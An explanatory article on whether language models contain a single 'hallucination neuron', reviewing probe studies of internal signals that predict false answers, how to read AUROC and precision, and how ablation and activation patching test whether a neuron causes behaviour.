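# Is there a hallucination neuron in language models?

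## What would count as a hallucination neuron?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes give fluent, confident but false answers to factual questions, including questions about things that do not exist, and researchers call this hallucination. Researchers also use the word for other errors, such as a summary that contradicts its source, but here it means only these false answers. A hallucination neuron would be a single unit in the network whose activity rises when the model is about to give one.

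Many people know the idea from the lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* by Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy asked Falcon 7B, a small and by then old model, about Orson Kovats, an invented person. Over three runs, the model described Kovats as an American science fiction writer, then a character from a 1950s television show, then a former minor league baseball player. Karpathy suggested that there may be a neuron somewhere in the network that "lights up for when the model is uncertain". In that case, the neuron is "not currently wired up" to the words "I don't know", so the model gives its best guess in the confident style of its training text.

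The lecture also describes a remedy, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Developers ask the model a question several times and compare its replies with the correct answer. If it keeps failing, they add a training example in which the right reply is that it doesn't know. After enough of these examples, Karpathy says, the model links refusal to an internal neuron "that we presume exists". If the remedy works, something in the network must separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't, but a pattern spread over ten thousand neurons would do that as well as one neuron. Karpathy was offering a general audience a mental model, and the lecture contains no experiment that looks for the neuron.

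An earlier result made such a unit plausible. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment so closely that a simple cut-off on its value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all the units. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at a positive value, the network produced praise, and at a negative value it produced mostly complaints. The team wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), that they expected the phenomenon to be general among large networks trained this way.

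Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, made this precedent look weaker. They removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the film reviews and rose slightly on a second set of reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron was easy to interpret and did influence the text, but removing it had little effect on classification because the same information was available throughout the network.

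### The parts of a transformer

The sentiment network was an LSTM, an older design. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, and the search for a hallucination neuron repeatedly involves a few of their parts.

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word or a piece of a rarer one. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

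For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two components that read from it and add their output back to it. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward component, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into the output probabilities.

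Neurons, in the sense that matters here, are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the standard formula, which for a single neuron comes to

n = σ(w_in · x + b)

where x is the residual stream vector after rescaling, w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and σ is a fixed function that passes large positive sums through and flattens negative ones. The result n is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds n times a second list of weights, w_out, to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has one activation per token, and to say that it "fires" is to say that n is high at some particular token. There are a great many candidates. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons in each, or 348,160 in all.

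A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many activations that gives a single number. A single neuron is the special case where all the weights but one are zero. The distinction matters because a network can carry a clean signal that no individual neuron shows. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small transformer in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the same network they found a direction that responded to Arabic script, with sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would have missed it. Sentiment seems to be a similar case, since *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures it in a range of later language models.

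It is still reasonable to look for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activity into learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often use them because they expect neurons to be too hard to interpret. Whether a given signal sits in a few neurons has to be checked case by case.

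Developers first train a model only to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions or admitting ignorance. In Karpathy's picture, the base model already contains the neuron, and fine-tuning adds the wiring.

### Four meanings of "uncertain"

The lecture's neuron is supposed to light up when the model is uncertain, and "uncertain" can mean at least four different things.

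Uncertainty can mean that the model spreads its probability widely over possible next tokens. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. Some final-layer units, called entropy neurons, change the entropy but hardly affect which token ranks first. Entropy can be high without any doubt about facts, for example when a model is split between "2" and "two". Some researchers therefore measure semantic uncertainty instead, which, as *Semantic Entropy Neurons* explains, pools the probability of answers that mean the same thing.

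It can also mean that the model fails to recognise a name, as with Orson Kovats. Or it can mean that the statement is false, which depends on how the words relate to the world. A model that has absorbed a widespread mistake may repeat it even when its answers vary little and the name is familiar. Finally, it can mean that the model tends to answer whether or not it knows the answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a broad version of this over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request even at the expense of truth or safety.

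A single question can distinguish these. Karpathy asked another small model, Mistral 7B, how many Stanley Cups the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hasek won. The correct answer is two. The model had just correctly named one of Hasek's teams, the Buffalo Sabres, three times in a row, so the name was familiar. But it answered four on one attempt and said he never won on another. The imaginary replies below show other ways a model could fail or succeed.

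| Reply to the Hasek question | Spread over the next token | Name recognised | Statement | Answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four", with 95% of the probability | Narrow | Yes | False | Yes |
| "Two", with 35% of the probability | Wide | Yes | True | Yes |
| "Two", from a model that has never met the name but favours that number | Narrow | No | True | Yes |
| "I don't know", with nearly all the probability on "I" | Narrow | Yes | No claim made | No |

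A neuron that responded to unfamiliar names would score very well on a test full of invented people, but it would not fire for the confident "four". A neuron that responded whenever the model answered rather than declined would be active for every reply except "I don't know", including both correct ones. Either might be mistaken for a hallucination neuron if the test questions happened to suit it.

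The same ambiguity arises with questions about made-up subjects. *Small language models hallucinate knowing something's off*, a forum post, starts with a question about the atmospheric pressure on "Planet Xylon". Leading models tend to reply that the planet seems fictional, while very small ones give a confident answer. We can't tell from that answer alone whether the small model failed to detect that the planet was fictional or detected it and answered anyway. Karpathy's picture depends on the second explanation being right.

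### What a dedicated neuron would have to do

To count as a hallucination neuron in the literal sense, a neuron's activation should be high before false answers and low otherwise, and this should hold across subjects. Other neurons should not be able to replace it, and altering it should change what the model does.

Some of these conditions are stricter than they look. A neuron has a separate value at every token, so anyone who claims that it is "high before false answers" has to specify where, such as at the end of the question or on the words of the answer itself, when the model is already writing the mistake. "Low otherwise" covers true answers, honest refusals, and all the ordinary text in which no factual question arises. Bricken and colleagues held their Arabic-script direction to similar standards. They asked whether it was active only on Arabic script, whether it was active on most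 Arabic script, and whether it had fitting effects on the output.

A hallucination neuron would also have to work across subjects, which is a hard requirement to meet. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained simple classifiers separately on 16 sets of questions to predict, from a model's internal state, whether its answer would be correct. Most of the directions the classifiers learned were nearly unrelated to one another. A direction that worked on one set often fell to about chance on another, although there was some transfer between sets of mathematics problems and between sets of factual questions. If that holds for neurons too, a neuron that flags wrong answers about film stars may be of no use for medicine.

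The sentiment neuron failed the requirement that nothing else could do the same job. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that detecting a behaviour from some neurons, or even influencing it through them, does not establish that the behaviour is located there. A neuron can track a behaviour even when many others would track it equally well.

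Changing a thermometer's reading doesn't warm the room, and a neuron that tracks uncertainty may likewise have no effect on behaviour, so that effect has to be tested separately. If Karpathy's neuron has no connection to the words "I don't know" until fine-tuning supplies one, it should fail that test in a base model. Turning it up there would produce no admissions of ignorance, even if it tracked uncertainty.

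The idea involves three separate claims: that one can detect a signal of a coming error, that the signal is in particular neurons, and that those neurons drive what the model says. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Much the same requirements apply to a small group of neurons, which is the version of the idea that researchers now mostly defend. The H-neurons that Gao and colleagues propose are fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons.

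### How reliable is "reliably"?

Researchers often score a candidate signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen false answer than for a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if a neuron has values of 0.9 and 0.4 on two false answers and 0.5 and 0.1 on two true ones, its value is higher for the false answer in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

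AUROC does not depend on how common false answers are. The usefulness of an alarm does, and heavily. Imagine a neuron that fires on 80% of false answers and 20% of true ones, which works out to an AUROC of 0.80. That is a realistic figure: Cavus and colleagues obtained 0.811 from nine neurons together on general trivia. Now imagine that the model gets 10% of its answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are false, and the neuron fires on 80 of them. The other 900 are true, and it fires on 180 of those. That makes 260 alarms, of which 80 are right:

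0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

About 31% of the alarms are correct, a share that statisticians call precision. The neuron also misses 20 false answers. Overall, it classifies 80% of answers correctly, which is worse than the 90% we would get by assuming every answer is true.

On a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers, the same neuron would look much better, with 80% of its alarms correct. Gao and colleagues, who write that their neurons "can reliably predict hallucination occurrences", tested them on balanced sets like this. Such sets are sensible for comparing detectors, but the results don't apply directly to a model that is usually right. If only 10% of answers were false, the imagined neuron would have to fire on about 2% of true answers instead of 20%, and still catch as many false ones, for 80% of its alarms to be correct.

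A flag that is right 31% of the time, when only 10% of answers are wrong, is a decent way to choose which answers to look up, but it is far from a reliable warning that the model is about to be wrong. Networks can contain much sharper detectors for some properties. In Bricken and colleagues' data, Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their direction was active. Activity in that direction raised the odds of Arabic script more than 3,000-fold, whereas the imagined neuron raises the odds of a false answer fourfold. Arabic script is a much easier target, though, because it can be recognized from the characters themselves, while nothing in the characters of "Hasek won four Stanley Cups" marks the sentence as false.

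## Does anything inside a model register that its answer will be false?

Looking for one neuron only makes sense if a model's activity contains some sign that its answer will be false. Researchers usually check for one with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's full output at one token and predicts whether the answer is true. On trivia questions, probes typically reach an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.95, depending on the model and which token is probed. The activity therefore does contain a signal, but researchers disagree about whether it reflects falsehood itself or something that often accompanies it, such as an obscure subject.

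### How to build a probe

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, give a typical recipe. They put each question to a model 32 times, after five worked examples that show it the right format. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere in its text. If the model gets a question right on 15 of the 32 attempts, the label for that question is 0.47. The researchers also record the vector h that the model's last layer produces at the last token of the question, before any of the answer exists. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

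p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is as close as possible to the labels. Teplica and colleagues used between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task and held out a fifth for testing. The held-out questions are essential because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit accidental patterns in its training set.

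The weights w define a direction, but there is an even simpler way to get one. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for questions a model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages. About 160 questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. A signal that depended on an intricate pattern would probably need far more data. Neither procedure changes the model, so a good score shows only that someone can read the signal, which the model may never use.

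The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict "P(IK)", the probability that the model knows the answer. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations that true and false statements produce. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which predict how widely a model's answers would vary in meaning across many samples. This avoids both sampling the answers and marking them right or wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes did somewhat worse than sampling.

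### When the signal appears

Some of the information about whether an answer will be correct is present before the model starts answering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the activations at the final token of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. On trivia, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. The direction learned from trivia also worked on other factual questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.88 on which country a city is in and 0.71 on the birth years of notable people, but 0.50, no better than chance, on school mathematics problems. The signal was weak in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. When a model replied "I don't know" unprompted, the question usually scored very low along the direction, below the questions that the model attempted and got wrong.

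If a model sometimes answers "two" and sometimes "four" to the same question, its activations at the end of the question are identical both times. Reading them at that point can therefore help estimate the odds of an error, but not identify which answer is wrong.

To detect whether a particular answer is false, a probe has to be applied to the answer itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models reply at any length and trained probes at every layer and at many positions in the text. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the reply began, and peaked at the words that answer the question, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B on trivia, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token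 of the whole reply. Earlier work had often used that final token, so it had probably underestimated the signal.

Obeso and colleagues looked for the signal in long texts, which can mix true and invented details. They had five models write detailed factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the names, dates and citations in them as supported or not. A linear probe scored each token as the model wrote it, and each name received the highest score of any of its tokens. On new prompts, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It did equally well on medical questions, which it was not trained on, while semantic entropy fell to 0.60. The probe's advantage was less consistent on short trivia answers. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the next token (0.94) slightly beat the linear probe (0.92).

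These probes are not yet reliable. When set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine names, the linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter model caught 65% of the invented ones. If one name in ten were invented, about 42% of its flags would be right. Errors in the labels also limit what anyone can conclude. When the researchers inserted errors into passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

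A signal also appears just after the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B roughly 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break following the answer. A transformer processes text in order, so these activations can't reflect the later request to check. Among the wrong answers alone, the probe predicted which ones the model would go on to reject with an AUROC of 0.96. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.72.

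That figure is high, but the probe was predicting the model's later verdict, which missed two thirds of the errors. The signal at the line break comes after the model has written the false answer, but it did affect behaviour. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer and then restored the activations at that one token, the model recovered its ability to reject errors.

Activations from the first and last steps of a reply may complement one another in detecting hallucination. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that combines the two and reports that it outperforms earlier detectors.

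### Errors about familiar subjects

People could often guess which questions a model will get wrong without looking inside it. A model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure village councillor than about Einstein. A probe that has only learned to tell obscure subjects from famous ones will miss confident mistakes about famous people, such as the wrong answers about Hasek.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving two models 12,293 factual sentences to complete and sorting the wrong completions into two kinds. For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, the answer had depended on the name, and they called the error an associated hallucination.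 One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. The other errors were unassociated, such as a guess that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
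|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, even though they aren't derived from the model's activations. On associated errors the probe's score drops to 0.69, and to 0.63 in the other model, Mistral 7B. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false.

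Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they were more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They accounted for about 29% of mistakes on the most-viewed subjects and about 1% on the least-viewed. They also limit the remedy that Karpathy describes. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, along with 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly. When they trained it on questions that had produced associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

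This result is partly due to how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors and correct answers are bound to be similar on that internal measure. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The probe's score of 0.69 is also better than chance. Page views and answer probability were both useless for detecting associated errors, so the probe must have used other information.

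Other experiments also point towards familiarity. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the most extreme scores for Mistral 7B on birth-year questions, the highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included the one for *Winnie-the-Pooh* writer A. A. Milne, whose birth the model dated ten years too late. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes could identify questions that the model answered in many different ways (0.84 to 0.90), but they were much worse at identifying those on which it kept repeating the same mistake (0.59 to 0.67).

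*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly, though it studies a score that researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce rather than a probe on an ordinary model. On 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong on all 16 attempts, its "feeling of knowing" score averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Adding a few related words before the question raised the score by 0.49 compared with adding unrelated words. False sentences on the topic also raised the score, while making the answers slightly less accurate.

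This may result from how the signal arises. Teplica and colleagues damaged a model's input, restored parts of its internal activity one at a time, and tracked both the correct answer's probability and the probe's confidence. The two mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that the probe detects a by-product of recall. However, when the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the activity at the word "Google" in the question made the model less likely to answer "Google" but made the probe more confident.

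Two results are hard to explain by familiarity alone. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues used their probe to pick one of the 30 answers the model had given to the same question. The subject's fame and the question's difficulty are the same for all 30 answers, so neither can help with the choice. When the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, or switched between a right and a wrong answer, the probe's choices were more accurate than the model's usual answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The second result comes from a test Kumaran and colleagues ran on wrong answers only, in which their probe separated the errors the model would reject from those it would accept.

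The hardest cases may be those in which the model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected facts that a model reliably gave when asked directly, then found other ways of asking that led it to answer wrongly. Such confident errors occurred at rates of 9% to 43%. General methods for reducing hallucination did disproportionately badly on these errors, and probes trained specifically on them did only 1% to 5% better.

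### How much is visible from outside

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the text of the question, without the model's activations. When they moved both classifiers from trivia to new kinds of factual question, the probe nearly always did better. On questions about cities, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.88 and the text classifier 0.67. On trivia, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, it scored 0.85 and the probe 0.80, so trivia alone would not have shown that the activations add anything. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics are hard, which helped little on other kinds of question.

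Before a model answers, its activations contain a good deal of information about difficulty in general. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes could predict how hard people find a problem more accurately than they could predict the model's own success rate. The probes became steadily worse at predicting the model's success as the researchers let it reason for longer, but they still outperformed baselines that used only the question's words or length.

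Once the model has written an answer, it is harder for a probe to show an advantage, because the text itself contains clues to whether the answer is false. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. They also warn that crude rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a signal where there is none. For example, a rule that searches the reply for an accepted name could favour longer replies, and a probe might then learn to detect length.

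Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations added to a more thorough baseline, which combined the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. When models had to recall catalogue numbers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain in AUROC was 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for another. There was little room for improvement, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models. On multiple-choice questions, the gain for Llama 3.1 8B was larger, at 0.039, even though the baseline included the full reply.

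These controls weaken the idea that models have a great deal of hidden knowledge about their errors. They are weaker evidence against an internal signal, because a model could carry the same information internally that an observer can infer from its output. Villuri and colleagues asked the very small Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, and the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so with a score of 0.89. The output scores favoured "yes" so strongly that the answer never changed, and correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This resembles Karpathy's picture of a signal that isn't connected to the right words, but the premises were in the prompt, so the experiment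 did not test the recall of facts.

The signal may not be specific to the model's own errors either. Obeso and colleagues tested their more powerful probes, which also make small adjustments to the model, on text that other models had written. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read the finished answer, and a probe that uses only the second model's activations reaches an AUROC of 0.89. Answer length explains little of this, because the AUROC was still 0.88 among answers of similar length.

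In Obeso and colleagues' tests, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it contained true facts that the smaller models had never learned. This explanation would make sense if the signal at the answer tokens comes from comparing a statement with what the model has stored, regardless of who wrote the statement. A neuron that carried this signal should also respond when a user types a false statement into the prompt.

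## How can one test whether a single neuron does the job?

A probe reads a whole layer, so even an accurate probe doesn't show which neurons carry the signal or whether the model uses it. Researchers looking for a single neuron usually start by ranking neurons, which only requires recording activations. To find out whether a highly ranked neuron matters, they then have to change its activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

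### Ranking neurons one by one

The simplest search is to pick a token, such as the last one in the question, and record every neuron's activation there over many questions. Each neuron's AUROC then measures how well its activation separates the questions the model answered incorrectly from those it answered correctly.

Picking the best of many neurons is risky because some will score well by chance. Suppose all 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B were useless for telling false answers from true ones, and we ranked them by AUROC on 100 answers of each kind. A typical neuron's AUROC would be about 0.04 away from 0.5, and the highest would be about 0.69 if the neurons varied independently. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the highest would still be about 0.56. On new questions these neurons would score around 0.5, so a neuron chosen on one set of questions has to be tested on another.

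Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a stricter ranking in *Do I Know This Entity?*, but for the learned units of sparse autoencoders, called latents, instead of neurons. They measured how often each latent was active on names the model knew facts about and on names it didn't, and took the difference. They then ranked the latents by their worst result across basketball players, films, cities and songs, and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random text. The same rules would suit neurons, but they would need a cut-off for "active", since neurons in most current models are rarely at exactly zero.

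Ranking neurons one by one can also miss those that are informative only in combination. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse probe on all the neurons at once. Such a probe keeps only a few neurons, but its choice among similar ones may be unstable.

### Removing or rescaling a neuron

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, either zero (zero ablation) or the neuron's average over a large set of text (mean ablation). If a neuron stays near 2.0 on ordinary text and rises to 2.6 before false answers, zeroing it removes both the 0.6 that might be a signal and the constant 2.0 that later layers have always received. Mean ablation removes little more than the 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

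Researchers can also scale a neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor. A factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation, and a factor of 2 doubles the neuron's contribution. If the neuron promotes false answers, scaling it down should reduce them and scaling it up should increase them. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* describes such an experiment on neurons associated with invented references. Scaling can't show what a neuron whose activation is zero would do if it became active, because any multiple of zero is zero.

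Neither method easily shows what a neuron is for. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation affects the output if the activations matter for any of these. A neuron whose removal changes answers to factual questions might only help with grammar.

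### Copying one activation between two runs

Activation patching is more specific because it uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Ferrando and colleagues give two example questions, "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player and Brown is invented. The questions have the same grammar and ask for the same kind of fact, so neither the grammar nor the kind of fact can explain a difference in the model's response. Ideally the two names also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one question has a counterpart in the other.

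The experiment needs a measure of how strongly the model prefers refusing to answering. The scores that a model converts into probabilities are called logits. Suppose the model's refusals begin with "I", as in "I don't have that information", and its answers begin with "He". The preference for refusing is then

D = logit("I") − logit("He")

We run the model on both questions and save the candidate neuron's activation at the last token of each name. Then we rerun the James question, replacing the neuron's activation at the last token of the name with the value from the Brown run. The later layers recompute everything that depends on it. The numbers below are made up.

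| Run | Neuron's activation | Logit of "I" | Logit of "He" | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0.2 | 10.0 | 14.0 | −4.0 |
| Brown | 3.1 | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| James, with Brown's activation copied in | 3.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 | −3.3 |

The patch moved D by 0.7, and the full gap between the two questions is 7.0. The effect as a fraction of the gap is

F = (D_patched − D_James) / (D_Brown − D_James) = 0.7 / 7.0 = 0.10

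*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this normalisation. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect. A value of 1 means the patched model prefers refusing to answer about James as strongly as it does about Brown. For one neuron among hundreds of thousands, 0.10 would be a large effect.

D is still negative after the patch, so the model would still answer the question, and an experimenter who only counted refusals would record no effect. Probabilities can mislead too, because the same change in D can move them by different amounts. If "I" and "He" were the only options, the patch would raise D by 0.7 and the probability of refusing from 1.8% to 3.6%. In a model that was initially evenly split, the same change in D would raise that probability from 50% to 67%.

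Logit differences can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, because a patch that simply damages the model can make all its logits more alike. If the damage made the logits for "I" and "He" equal, D would rise from −4 to 0 and F would be 4/7, or 0.57, even if the neuron had nothing to do with refusing. Looking at the two logits separately and patching unrelated neurons for comparison both help to catch this.

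We could also do the reverse and copy the James activation into the Brown run. The first patch tests whether the neuron's activation is enough to push the model towards refusing, and the reverse patch tests whether the refusal depends on it. The two results can differ. If either of two neurons is enough to cause a refusal, switching one on in the James run produces a refusal, but switching one off in the Brown run changes nothing because the other is still active. If a refusal requires both neurons, switching one on in the James run changes nothing, but switching one off in the Brown run prevents the refusal.

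A high F does not show where the model first detected that the name was unfamiliar. A neuron in a late layer receives the results of all the earlier processing, so copying its activation can copy those results too. A neuron could have a very high F even if it only turns a decision to refuse into the word "I". Path patching, a refinement that lets a change reach only one chosen later component, helps distinguish parts that affect the output directly from those that act through others.

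The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. James and Brown differ in familiarity, so a neuron that passes this test may only detect unfamiliar names. To test for a signal of falsehood, we would need pairs of equally familiar subjects, where the model is right about one and wrong about the other. We should also check that the neuron affects the choice between a true and a false answer, as well as the choice between answering and refusing.

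### Faster methods for searching the whole network

Patching every neuron in Gemma 3 4B at a single token would take 348,160 runs for each pair of questions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs the network's calculations backwards to find the slope of D with respect to each activation, which is how much D changes for a small change in that activation. It then multiplies each slope by the difference in that activation between the two runs. The neuron in the example changed by 2.9, so a slope of 0.25 would give an estimated effect of 0.725, close to the true 0.7.

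The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change, but it often doesn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early test of the approximation, compared the two methods on connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) describes one way the method can miss an effect altogether. If the model gives almost no attention to a token, a small change makes hardly any difference, so the slope is near zero even when a full patch would redirect the attention.

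Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Their correction adds a second term that measures how the slope changes. Applying it in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio of this term to the original estimate can also flag an unreliable estimate, since a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the neuron in the example, the ratio would be about 0.03.

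Another method, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), averages the slope over several points between the two runs. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slope with a rule for passing credit back from one layer to the next. All of these methods produce a shortlist of neurons, which still need to be tested with exact patching.

Attribution graphs map a chain of influences from the prompt to the output. They typically use transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers with units that are easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know.

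That is close to the mechanism in Karpathy's lecture, but a unit in a transcoder isn't a neuron in the model. Because a transcoder works on one token at a time, the original graphs also omitted the calculations that determine what attention brings in from other tokens. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledges this and adds a method for including those calculations. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a neuron, but these need to be tested by intervening on the model itself.

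### Tracing the "I know" signal

Teplica and colleagues (NAACL 2025) ran restoration experiments whose target was a probe's estimate of whether the model knows the answer, rather than a refusal. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They studied eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, three base and five fine-tuned, with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

For each of 100 factual questions, they ran the model normally, then ran it again with the input for the subject's name replaced by zeros, which removed information the model needed. In further runs they kept the name zeroed but restored the activity from the normal run at one location, meaning one token at one stage of one layer. The locations included the outputs of feed-forward components and the residual stream before and after them. After each restoration they recorded m, the probability of the first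 token of the correct answer, and p, the probe's output.

If recall and confidence depend on the same parts of the network, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For instance, if a restoration brings the correct token halfway back to its normal probability, it should bring the probe halfway back too. In most cases this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m across locations. It did better than chance in 403 of 414 tests, each on one model and one question.

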